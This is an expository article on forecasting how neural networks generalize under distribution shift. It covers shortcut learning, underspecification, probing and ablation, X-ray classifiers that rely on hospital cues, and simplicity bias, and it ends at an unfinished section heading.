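# Predicting out-of-distribution generalization from the features a network has learned

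## Why test scores do not settle how a network will behave on new data

Out-of-distribution generalization is how well a trained machine-learning model performs on data that differ systematically from its training data. A neural network learns by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its computation, to lower its loss, a measure of how far its answers on training examples are from the correct ones. Its developers then measure its accuracy on a test set, usually a random portion of the same collection that they kept out of training. A good test score is decent evidence that the network will do well on more examples of the same kind, but much weaker evidence that it will do well on photographs from a new camera or sentences with an unusual construction. Networks with equal test scores can differ greatly in accuracy on such data. Some researchers have tried to predict these differences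 from a network's activations (the intermediate values it computes between input and answer) and the properties of the input that those values encode.

*A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines distribution shift using two probability distributions. Training examples, each an input X with its correct answer Y, come from P_tr(X, Y), and later examples come from P_te(X, Y). The later data are in-distribution (ID) if the two distributions are equal and out-of-distribution (OOD) if they differ, in which case a distribution shift has occurred. Yu and colleagues point out that no model can cope with every shift, since the new data might bear no resemblance to the old. A claim that a network generalizes OOD therefore means little unless it specifies the shift.

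### Features and shortcuts

A feature is a property of the input that the network's activations encode, such as an object's shape or the background color. It is a core feature if its relation to the correct answer still holds after a given distribution shift, and a spurious feature if it predicts the answer in training but not after the shift. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a spurious feature and scores well on in-distribution data.

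*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses a toy set of images to illustrate why test scores are not enough. Every training image shows either a star, at the top right or bottom left, or a moon, at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules sort these images correctly: go by shape, go by position, or count the white pixels, because the moons are smaller. All three also work on a test set with the same layout, so test accuracy cannot distinguish them. A small fully connected network learned the position rule, and its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer indicated shape. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole image, could not have learned the position rule, so the outcome depends on the architecture as well as the data. The same problem occurs outside toy datasets. Some classifiers recognize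 cows by the grass under them, and a pneumonia detector had learned to recognize which hospital a scan came from.

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, complain that the field has no unified formal definition of a shortcut and list three in use: a feature that works on ID data and fails under shift, a feature whose correlation with the label is not causal, and a feature that tiny adversarial changes to the input can break. The definitions above follow the first, so whether a feature is spurious depends on the data it is used on. For example, grass is a good sign of a cow as long as every photograph comes from a pasture.

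### Colored MNIST, where the shortcut has the lower loss

In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) used MNIST, a collection of grayscale images of handwritten digits, to build a dataset in which color is a misleading cue. They gave each image a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, and then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so no rule based on the digit's shape can be right more than about 75% of the time. They then colored each image red or green to match its final label, with a deliberate error rate of 20% in one training set, 10% in another and 90% in the test set.

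| How often the feature gives the right label | Training set 1 | Training set 2 | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Color | 80% | 90% | 10% |

Across the two training sets, which are about the same size, color indicates the correct label 85% of the time. A network can use both color and shape, but this is no more accurate than using color alone. The two features indicate different labels on 32.5% of the training images. Color is right and shape wrong on 0.85 × 0.25, or about 21%, and the reverse holds on 0.15 × 0.75, or about 11%, so color is always the better guess when they disagree. A network that minimizes its training loss will therefore rely mainly on color, and after the shift it will be wrong on most images.

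Over ten runs, ordinary training gave 87.4% accuracy on the training sets and 17.1% on the test set, far below the 50% expected from guessing. A rule based only on color would have scored 85% and 10%, so these networks were using a little more than color, and they had probably memorized some training images. The same kind of network, given only grayscale images, reached 73.5% in training and 73.0% on the test. The networks could therefore learn to use shape, but with color available they relied mainly on color because it predicted the training labels more accurately.

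Anyone who chose between the color network and the grayscale network by accuracy on the training distribution would have picked the one that did far worse on the test set. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed a method that discourages a network from relying on color. It keeps the two training sets separate and penalizes reliance on any feature whose relation to the label varies between them, as color's does (80% against 90%). The method scored 70.8% in training and 66.9% on the test set, so it was more robust than the color network, but its training accuracy was more than 16 points lower.

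Colored MNIST is an easy case to forecast, though. Anyone who knows the figures in the table and how the data will shift can predict the failure by hand, without examining the network, and can expect every network trained this way to fail in roughly the same manner.

### Underspecification, where the loss does not favor either rule

The star-and-moon images are a harder case because several rules fit the training data equally well. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different predictors with about the same accuracy on held-out ID data. They distinguish this from structural failure, where the best possible ID predictor has to use the spurious feature, as in Colored MNIST. In an underspecified problem, a predictor with the right rule may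 do just as well in-distribution as one with the wrong rule, and arbitrary details of the training run determine which one training produces.

D'Amour and colleagues' simplest illustration uses a textbook model of an epidemic rather than a neural network. The model has two parameters, the transmission rate β and the average duration D of an infection. Early on, while almost everybody is still susceptible, the number of infected people grows exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so the early case counts determine only that difference. A β of 0.5 per day with infections lasting 5 days gives a growth rate of 0.3 per day, and so does a β of 0.4 with infections lasting 10 days. Both pairs fit the early data identically, but their later predictions differ. In the researchers' simulation, two such pairs predicted peaks that were orders of magnitude apart, and the pair that the fitting procedure returned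 depended on its starting point.

They then looked for the same thing in fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in the random seed used in training. All scored close to 75.9% on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's ordinary score barely predicted its score on the corrupted images, though this finding deserves some caution because the ordinary scores varied too little to reveal much of a correlation. The size of the effect also depended a lot on the shift. The standard deviation was only 0.3 points on brightened images and 0.2 on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unfamiliar settings.

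In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a language model that Google had released the year before. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a narrower task, in this case judging whether one sentence entails another, using examples from a collection called MNLI. All 100 copies started from the same pretrained BERT and saw the same examples. They differed only in the order of the examples and the initial weights of the small classifier on top.

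On MNLI's held-out examples, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The copies also mostly agreed on individual examples. All 100 got the same 6,526 of the 9,815 examples right and the same 526 wrong, and any two copies gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on HANS, a test set built to detect reliance on shallow rules. One such rule, the lexical overlap heuristic, is to answer "entailment" whenever all the words of the second sentence occur in the first. The rule works well enough on MNLI, but it fails when the second sentence swaps the subject and object of the first, since "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not entail "the lawyer visited the doctor". On such swaps, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, and on sentences with a prepositional phrase, such as "the judge behind the manager saw the doctors", it ranged from 4%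 to 76%.

Guessing would give 50% on HANS. The average on subject-object swaps was 19%, so most copies leaned toward the heuristic, and none had mastered the construction. On passives ("the senators were helped by the managers"), no copy got above 4%. Underspecification therefore has limits. Training pushed all 100 copies the same way on passives, though it left their behavior on swaps undetermined.

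McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many minima that are equally good for training, and that chance decides which one a run reaches. Later work gives this some support. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues found in 2022 that the copies that did relatively well on the overlap sentences and those that failed lie in separate basins of the loss. Sorting the copies by basin gives nearly the same two groups as sorting them by HANS accuracy, so the weights contain information about this difference that the MNLI scores do not.

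These results are old, and the networks were tiny by present standards, so the percentages are not estimates for current systems. The same general problem remains, because a network's test score still does not settle how it will behave on new data.

### Represented features and used features

If the difference lies in the weights, finding it requires knowing which features the network uses as well as which it represents. The usual tool for detecting represented features is a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property off the network's activations. If a probe can tell from the activations whether a word is a noun, the network represents that feature, but its answers may not depend on it. The network uses a feature only if changing the feature changes the output. Testing this requires an intervention such as ablation, which means removing or neutralizing part of the network or its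 activations and seeing what happens to the answers.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, showed that the information a probe can find in a network's activations can differ greatly from the information the network uses. They trained a linear probe to detect a grammatical property from BERT's activations, projected out the directions the probe relied on, and trained a new probe on what remained. They repeated this until no probe did appreciably better than always guessing the most common answer. Then they had BERT predict words from the altered activations.

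A probe could detect the start of a phrase from BERT's representations with 85% accuracy, against 59% for guessing. Erasing that information barely changed BERT's word prediction accuracy, which was 94.0% before and 94.2% after. A probe could read part of speech with 92% accuracy, and erasing it lowered word prediction from 94.1% to 61.9%. Erasing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 89.7%, so general damage to the representations did not explain the drop. The drop also disappeared when the researchers gave the model the part-of-speech labels and retrained its final layers. Across the six properties they tested, probe accuracy had essentially no correlation with how much erasing a property affected word prediction.

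The experiment covers only six properties, and it has other limits. The 94% comes from a setting in which the input includes the word BERT has to predict. When that word was masked, erasing phrase starts did lower accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.9%. The method also erases only what a linear probe can find, and Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer needed them in the last one. Finally, removing information tests only whether the network needs it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, contrasts removal with activation patching, in which the researcher copies the relevant part of the activations from one input into the processing of another. If the answer changes accordingly, that part was sufficient to produce the behavior.

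Predicting OOD behavior requires knowing which of its learned features a network uses to choose its answers. A network trained on Colored MNIST may represent both shape and color, but we can't infer from this how it will answer when the two conflict, as they often do in the test set. The 100 BERT copies are probably another example. They all started from the pretrained model that Elazar and colleagues examined, and a probe could read grammatical relations between words from that model with 76% accuracy, against 11% for guessing. The copies that failed on every subject-object swap may well have had the relevant grammar in their activations without using it to choose their answers.

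Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, found internal patterns that predicted which rule a network would follow, even though ablation showed that the patterns did not carry out the rule and sometimes worked against it. A forecast of which rule a network uses can therefore rest on patterns that are only correlated with that rule.

### What a forecast can draw on, and when

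A forecast can draw on the network's outputs, its internal features, or its training history, meaning the data, the architecture and the settings of the run. For Colored MNIST, the training history is enough. But the histories of the 100 BERT copies differ only in random details, so a forecast based on the training recipe would be the same for all of them. Their outputs on MNLI also help little because they are nearly identical. The other options are to examine the copies' internal features or to find distinguishing inputs, on which the rival rules give different answers. Half of the thirty kinds of example in HANS are such inputs. When distinguishing inputs are available, running the test is simpler than forecasting its result, but someone has to think of the rival rule first.

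Forecasts also differ in how much they assume about the new data. Some are made before anyone has the shifted inputs. Yu and colleagues, who classify evaluation methods by the test data they require, consider this generally the hardest setting, and the methods they list for it look for stable properties of the model or the training data. This setting also matters most for goal misgeneralization, in which an agent trained with a correct reward competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations, because the aim is to identify such an agent before deployment.

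Predicting accuracy is easier when the shifted inputs are available, even if they are unlabeled. *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?* (2020) predicts accuracy without labels, using summary statistics of the test set. Calibrating on labeled shifted data is easier still. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) describes a method that fits a line relating some statistic to accuracy across several labeled shifted data sets, then uses the line to predict accuracy on another data set. Such a line can be very accurate and still fail on a shift unlike those used to fit it.

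Published papers do not always keep these situations apart. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) built *ODP-Bench*, a common benchmark for forecasts from unlabeled data, because earlier papers had used inconsistent evaluation protocols and mostly covered only a few kinds of shift. A subtler confusion arises when a researcher chooses an internal measure from among many because it matched known OOD results, then computes it from ID data alone. The forecast looks as if it was made in advance, but it is a calibrated one, because labeled data influenced the choice of measure.

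## Chest X-ray classifiers that read the hospital instead of the disease

Chest X-rays are a good first case because the distribution shift is real (a new hospital), and because several research groups have both measured the drop in performance and looked for the cues behind it. The pneumonia detector mentioned earlier, which had learned to recognize where a scan came from, is one example. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a convolutional network on scans from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, or from both, then tested it on scans from a third hospital system, in Indiana.

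They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen scan with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen one without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Training data | AUC at NIH | AUC at Mount Sinai | AUC on both pooled | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
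| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The networks trained at a single hospital did clearly worse at the other one. The network trained on both did very well on the pooled test set, but within each hospital it was only about as good as the network trained there alone. This gap arose because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai scans showed pneumonia, against 1.2% of the NIH scans. In the pooled data, about 91% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the other scans came from the NIH. Given a scan with pneumonia and one without, a network can therefore usually rank the pneumonia scan higher just by recognizing the hospital. When Zech and colleagues ignored the images and ranked each scan by its hospital's pneumonia rate, the AUC was 0.861.

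The pooled network's 0.815 at Indiana was the highest of the three, so its drop from 0.931 seems to reflect an inflated internal score more than a reduced ability to detect pneumonia. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.745 to 0.885.

A second experiment isolates the cue better. Zech and colleagues assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall, and varied only each hospital's share of the cases. When 5% of patients at each hospital had pneumonia, the network scored 0.739 on new scans from the two hospitals and 0.732 at Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 internally and 0.641 at Indiana. The internal gain is clear, but the loss at Indiana is less certain because the confidence intervals overlap.

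### COVID-19 scans from separate sources

Early in the pandemic, developers had few scans of COVID-19 patients, and many took their positive examples from one collection and their negative examples from another. Any systematic difference between the two collections then predicts the diagnosis perfectly. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) reproduced this practice, with positives from a collection of 408 radiographs gathered from publications and websites, and negatives from the NIH's collection of 112,120. The resulting networks did very well on held-out scans from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on a second dataset, from Spain.

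Networks trained on the Spanish data also did well internally and poorly on the first dataset, even though the Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region and the same research team had published both. DeGrave and colleagues considered two other explanations for the drop. Simpler models had the same gap, so excess capacity did not explain it. The gap also persisted when they counted a Spanish scan as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 on it, so differences in how the collections defined a case did not explain it either.

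To find out what the networks were using, they turned to saliency maps, which assign each pixel a number for its contribution to the network's output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, meaning how much the output would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. A gradient covers only small changes, though, and a network that is already certain of its answer may hardly react to a small change in the very marker that made it certain. DeGrave and colleagues used a method called Expected Gradients, which considers the whole path from a reference image to the image in question. The contribution of pixel i in image x is

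φ_i(x) = E[(x_i − x′_i) · ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i]

where f is the network's output, x′ is a reference image and E is an average over many draws of x′ and α. The computation runs as follows:

1. Draw a reference image x′ at random, in this study from the COVID-negative training scans.
2. Draw a number α between 0 and 1 and blend the two images, so that 0 gives the reference and 1 gives the scan under inspection.
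3. Compute the gradient of the output with respect to pixel i at the blended image.
4. Multiply it by the difference in that pixel between the scan and the reference.
5. Repeat with new draws and average the results.

Suppose the output were 3 times the brightness of a marker pixel plus 1 times the brightness of a lung pixel. The gradients would be 3 and 1 everywhere. If the two pixels had values of 1 and 0.5 in the scan and averaged 0 and 0.3 in the references, the map would assign 3.0 to the marker and 0.2 to the lung. The total, 3.2, is the difference between the output for this scan and the average output for the references. A map like this locates the pixels that matter, but it doesn't identify which property of them the network responds to. It could highlight a lung because the network responds to signs of infection there or because it responds to the sharpness of the scanner.

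The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted the diaphragm, the edges of the image, and annotations such as arrows and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. As a second check, DeGrave and colleagues trained two image-generating networks, one to turn negative scans into convincing positive ones and the other to do the reverse. These networks changed the opacity of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but they also added or removed side markers and altered the image borders. Because this method reveals differences between the collections whether or not a classifier uses them, the researchers also confirmed that their classifiers reliably gave the altered scans the opposite diagnosis.

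The most direct evidence comes from editing the scans by hand. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the side markers between one COVID-19-positive scan and one negative scan. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose by a factor of about a million for the negative patient and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive patient. Out of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, only four raised the negative patient's odds more than the marker swap did, and none lowered the positive patient's odds more.

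### Whether inspection could have come first

None of these methods requires scans from a new hospital, so DeGrave and colleagues could have used them to warn of a problem before the external test. By their account, though, they ran the external test first and then looked for cues to explain the failure. They also knew that Zech and colleagues had found similar markers in pneumonia scans. Even without examining the network, anyone who knew that the positives and negatives came from different collections could have predicted trouble.

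Inspection revealed some cues that the external test could not expose, such as the patient's position, because they differed between positive and negative scans in both datasets. A network could therefore exploit them at the new hospitals too. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that even the external score may overstate how much real pathology the networks detected.

### Cues that the inspector does not suspect

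Side markers are easy to find because they are visible, confined to one spot and already suspected by researchers. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested explanation methods in harder conditions. They trained networks to judge bone age from hand radiographs, arthritis from knee radiographs and breed from photographs of dogs. In the training images of one class, they planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To check whether a network relied on this cue, they added it to images the network had assigned to other classes and counted how often the network switched its answer to the class with the planted cue. They called networks that switched more than 85% of the time "spurious" and those that switched less than 10% of the time "normal".

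They then compared saliency maps on a similarity index that is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. For tagged hand radiographs, maps from the four saliency methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 against an ideal map highlighting only the tag, so someone who already suspects the tag can confirm that a network relies on it. But maps from normal networks that did not rely on the tag scored between 0.46 and 0.61 against the same ideal, so the methods are prone to false alarms. No method reliably revealed reliance on the blurred background, even when the inspector knew to look for it.

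An inspector who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at images without one. On those images, the maps from spurious and normal networks had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 under three of the methods and 0.75 under the fourth. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods do not reveal an unknown cue. The three low scores weaken the support for this conclusion, since they mean the maps differed quite a lot. But an inspector usually has no normal network for comparison, and a map of an untagged image cannot highlight a tag.

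They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier on a scale from 1 to 5. Without explanations, the median rating for a spurious classifier was 4. Explanations lowered it to 3 among participants who had not been warned about possible cues, so they became warier but did not reject the classifier. The median fell below 3 only among participants who had both a warning and TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a class depends on a concept. The user has to supply example images of the concept, so TCAV cannot test for a cue that nobody has thought of.

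*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this conclusion. It proposes another way to score explanations when the user does not know the cue, and finds that some explanations may be effective.

### Measuring what the network encodes

Researchers can also measure a suspected feature in the representation itself. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, did this for age, race and sex, which networks can infer from medical images far better than radiologists can. They trained 3,456 networks on a collection of about 357,000 chest X-rays from Boston, varying the diagnostic task, the attribute, the training method, the settings and the random seed. They then froze each network's features and trained a linear probe to predict the attribute from them. They also measured each network's fairness gap, the difference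 between two groups in how often it missed disease in sick patients.

On in-distribution scans, networks that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps in error rates between groups. The correlation was 0.82 for age when the task was to recognize a scan with no disease, and 0.59 for sex when the task was to detect a collapsed lung. But a network's in-distribution gap poorly predicted its gap on scans from other hospitals. Across 16 combinations of task and attribute, the correlation between the two gaps was 0.98 in one case and negative in five. One network trained on scans from Stanford had practically no gap between men and women there. In Boston its gap was 3.2 percentage points, because the rate of missed disease was 3.9 points higher than at Stanford for women and only 0.8 points higher for men.

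Yang and colleagues then asked how a developer should choose a network using only the home data. Among networks with good overall performance, they compared eight selection criteria across 42 combinations of external dataset, task and attribute. Choosing the network whose features revealed the attribute least gave smaller fairness gaps at new hospitals, on average, than choosing the one with the smallest gap at home. The features were a better predictor here than the network's behavior at home, though of fairness rather than accuracy.

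The size of the advantage is hard to judge. The reported p-value is below 10⁻⁹⁰, which 42 settings could not produce on their own, so it probably reflects the 1,000 random resamples used in the comparison. Yang and colleagues also needed the external results to learn which of the eight criteria worked best, so the rule still needs testing at hospitals whose data were not used to choose it. They acknowledge that a network can encode race without using it for the diagnosis. Some of their training methods deliberately remove group information, which might shrink both the encoding and the gap without the weaker encoding causing the smaller gap.

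### Shortcuts inherited from foundation models

Many developers now start from a foundation model, a network pretrained on a large general collection, and train only a small classifier on its features. A shortcut in those features can then affect every classifier built on them. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) built a COVID-19 classifier on PubMedCLIP, a model trained to match radiology images with their captions. Its accuracy, averaged over positive and negative scans, was 88.6%. It classified every NIH scan correctly, but its accuracy on scans from the online COVID-19 collection was only 75.2%. It called 40% of the negative scans from that collection positive, though this was only 10 of 25 test images.

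Kauffmann and colleagues examined the features without reference to any diagnosis by splitting the similarity between two images' representations into contributions from pairs of patches, one in each image. In their examples, PubMedCLIP represented COVID-19 scans as similar because of the text printed on them. CLIP, the general-purpose model behind PubMedCLIP, also relied on text. Adding a logo to every picture in a truck-recognition task lowered the accuracy of a CLIP-based classifier from 85.0% to 80.5%, and removing the parts of an early layer that responded most to text restored it to 85.0%. The logo barely affected two models pretrained without captions, so the shortcut probably came from the pretraining method.

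This technique does not require the inspector to name a cue in advance, but text on X-rays was already a suspected cue, so an industrial example from the same study is a better test. Saliency maps for a simple program that detects manufacturing defects suggested that it relied mostly on the defects, with some unexplained contribution from the background. Kauffmann and colleagues split the contributions by spatial frequency as well as by pixel and found that the background part came from very fine detail. When they switched to image-resizing software that smooths out such detail, the share of missed defects rose from 4% to 26%. An explanation method can expose a cue that is invisible to the eye if the inspector chooses a description of the image in which the cue stands out.

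Foundation models may pass on demographic shortcuts too. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* describes a chest X-ray model that, across five datasets, missed disease more often in women, younger patients and Black patients. The model also encoded demographic information such as race more strongly than radiologists do.

### Working from a list of suspects

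The available tools mostly check for cues that someone already suspects, which is much easier than finding unsuspected ones. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each check a dataset for one named cue. They detected differences in sharpness and contrast between the positive and negative scans of COVIDx, an open COVID-19 dataset, and none in three other datasets. Sharpness is close to the blur that the saliency maps failed to reveal, so naming the cue first clearly helps. But the other three datasets could still contain cues that nobody thought to test for.

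*ShortKit-ML*, a framework that combines many shortcut detectors for medical-imaging features, requires labels for the attributes suspected of being shortcuts. On data with no shortcut, three of its detectors falsely reported one every time, at every representation size tested, so the framework relies on agreement between methods.

Zech and colleagues came closest to catching a cue they had not thought of. They trained a network to identify whether a portable scan at Mount Sinai came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department, and it was right on all 6,254 test scans. They didn't know why until they went through the images by hand and found that the departments used machines from different manufacturers and that the emergency department's scans were stored with inverted colors. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so a pneumonia classifier could have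 used these differences to predict it. The researchers could discover that some cue existed without suspecting the colors, but only because they already suspected the department and had a record of it for each scan.

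## Image pairs in which networks use only the simpler half

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) studies simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to prefer simple functions or features when several fit the data. The team built datasets in which they knew every useful feature and could rank the features by difficulty beforehand. With the X-ray classifiers, researchers usually had to work out afterward which cues the scans contained.

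Each image in the MNIST-CIFAR dataset joins a handwritten digit from MNIST to a small photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of labeled pictures. One class always pairs a zero with a car, and the other pairs a one with a truck. The digits are much easier to classify than the photographs. A linear classifier, which only adds up weighted pixel values, gets 99.9% of the digits right but only 68.9% of the photographs. The photographs are still nearly sufficient to tell the classes apart, since GoogLeNet, a convolutional network, reached 95.4% accuracy when given only the photographs.

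Shah and colleagues trained GoogLeNet and three other standard architectures on 50,000 images that each joined a digit to a photograph, and all four reached 100% accuracy. Accuracy on a test set with the same pairing doesn't show which half the networks used. If later data pair the digits with the wrong photographs, the spurious half is whichever one no longer indicates the correct label.

### Shuffling one half at a time

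To find out which half a network uses, Shah and colleagues replaced one half of each test image with the same half of a randomly chosen image, leaving the other half and the label unchanged. The network's accuracy falls to the 50% expected from guessing if it relies only on the replaced half, and stays the same if it ignores that half. They also compared the logits, the raw scores that a network converts into an answer, because a network's confidence could fall even if its answers stayed the same.

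Shuffling the digits in MNIST-CIFAR scattered the logits at random across the two classes. Shuffling the photographs left the distribution of logits essentially unchanged, so the networks were just as confident when the photograph contradicted the digit. Shah and colleagues point out that monitoring methods that look for a distribution shift in a network's outputs could therefore miss even a complete change in the photographs.

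Another version of the same test used synthetic data, where simplicity could be defined exactly. Each input was a list of 50 numbers, and a feature counted as simpler if a boundary using that feature alone needed fewer straight pieces to separate the classes. A linear feature needs one piece, because a single threshold separates positive from negative examples. In a "5-slab" feature, the classes alternate in five bands, so the boundary needs four pieces.

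Shah and colleagues trained several types of network on data with one linear feature and many 5-slab features, each of which perfectly predicted the label. The networks used only the linear feature. Shuffling it reduced the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well the logits separate the classes, to 0.5, while shuffling all the others left the area at 1.0. The result was the same with 249 complex features and one simple one. The networks had enough capacity and data to learn the complex features, because they reached 100% accuracy with them on data without the linear feature.

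In another version, Shah and colleagues made the linear feature noisy, so that it could give at most 95% accuracy, and combined it with 7-slab features that still predicted the labels perfectly. The networks scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on test data and fell to chance when the linear feature was shuffled. Unlike the networks trained on Colored MNIST, these relied on the feature that predicted the training labels less well, which lowered their in-distribution accuracy by about five points. Most of them fit more than 99% of their training examples, so they had probably memorized many of the noisy cases instead of learning the better rule.

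Several standard remedies failed. Tuning the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) did not help in the noisy version. With perfect features, the bias persisted under different optimizers and activation functions, and under dropout, which switches off random units during training. Ensembles, which combine the answers of several networks, and adversarial training, which uses inputs altered to provoke errors, also produced models that used none of the complex features. These models did make some use of additional simple features when the data contained them.

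Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer, trained on one linear feature, one 3-slab feature and noise. After training, the weights on the linear feature are roughly √d times as large as those on the 3-slab feature, where d is the number of inputs. They hypothesize that spurious features in real data also tend to be simple, but these experiments do not test that. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that the evidence came from semi-synthetic data because the field had no general, rigorous definition of a feature.

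### Forcing a network to use the photograph

More recently, Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, got networks to use the photographs, but only by changing how they were trained. The method uses the singular value decomposition, which breaks a weight matrix into separate directions and ranks them by how strongly each affects the layer's output. Yunis trained a small four-layer network normally on MNIST-CIFAR and recorded the top three input directions of each weight matrix. He then restarted training from new random weights and blocked the network from using the recorded directions. Each further round blocked three more directions.

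To measure reliance on each half, he replaced that half of each test image with one from the opposite class and kept the original label. In the early rounds, swapping the digits gave an error rate of nearly 100%, and swapping the photographs made no difference. In later rounds, swapping the photographs gave error rates above 70%.

This does not conflict with Shah and colleagues' result. Like their network, the network from the first, ordinary round did not use the photographs. Later networks used them because the blocked directions had removed most of the usable signal from the digits, which resembles Shah and colleagues' finding that networks learn the complex features once the simple one is gone. After the first round, error on ordinary held-out images rose as the networks shifted to using the photographs.

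Yunis also checked whether the early networks represented the photographs without using them. A linear probe on the middle layers distinguished cars from trucks with 65.1% accuracy for the early networks and 69.3% for the late ones. He takes this as evidence that the late networks extract more information, but the stated uncertainty on the second figure is 3.9 points, almost as large as the gap. A linear classifier on the raw pixels does about as well as either probe, so the 65.1% may only reflect information that passed through the early layers, rather than anything the networks learned about vehicles.

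The weights were more informative. After ordinary training, the top two directions in the first layer were recognizable as digit detectors, with little signal in the area covering the photograph. Someone with only the weights could have predicted that the network would follow the digit whenever the halves disagreed. But first-layer weights are unusually easy to interpret because they correspond to pixels. The blocking method barely helped in larger image classifiers. A probe on an ensemble trained this way scored 30.4% on a related task with different data, compared with 29.8% for an ordinary ensemble. Yunis suspects that the networks had relearned the same features in a rearranged form. If so, a new direction in the weights does not necessarily mean a new feature.

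### Why the simpler feature gets ahead

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derive a condition for when a network learns a spurious feature faster than a core one. In their model, each example has a label of +1 or −1, and the core feature always matches it. The spurious feature also takes the values +1 and −1, and it matches the label in a share *a* of the examples. One part of the network sees only the core feature, another sees only the spurious feature, and the network adds their outputs. The strengths b_c and b_s measure how quickly each part's output responds to training. The derivation then goes as follows:

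1. Before training, the output is zero on average, so every example pushes the output toward its own label with the same average force, 1/2.
2. In the core part, all these pushes agree. Its output grows in the right direction at the rate b_c/2.
3. In the spurious part, a share *a* of the examples push one way and a share 1 − *a* push the other way. The net push is *a* − (1 − *a*) = 2*a* − 1, so the output grows at the rate b_s(2*a* − 1)/2.
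4. The network therefore learns the spurious feature faster at the start if b_s(2*a* − 1) > b_c.

Suppose the spurious feature has strength b_s = 2 and the core feature has strength b_c = 1. The spurious feature dominates early training when b_s, multiplied by the agreement rate minus the disagreement rate, is greater than b_c. If the two features agree on 95% of the examples, this product is 2 × 0.9 = 1.8, so the spurious feature dominates. If they agree on 70%, it is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, so the core feature is ahead. The two are equal at 75% agreement.

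The condition also determines what happens to examples on which the features disagree. With 95% agreement, the network's output on these examples initially moves away from the correct label at a rate of (1.8 − 1)/2 = 0.4, so their loss rises while the loss on the other examples falls. With 70% agreement, the output moves slowly toward the correct label. In MNIST-CIFAR, the two halves agree on every training image, so *a* = 1 and the stronger half gets ahead, however small its advantage.

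The model assumes a separate subnetwork for each feature and treats training in the neural tangent kernel regime, an idealization in which a network's internal features stay fixed while its output changes. The condition covers only the beginning of training, and the feature a network learns first is not always the one it relies on later. Li and colleagues found that their networks quickly learned the color in a two-class version of Colored MNIST but later came to rely mostly on the digit. Fazla and Hashemi also leave the two strengths as unknown quantities, so forecasting with the condition requires a way to measure them.

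### Gradient starvation

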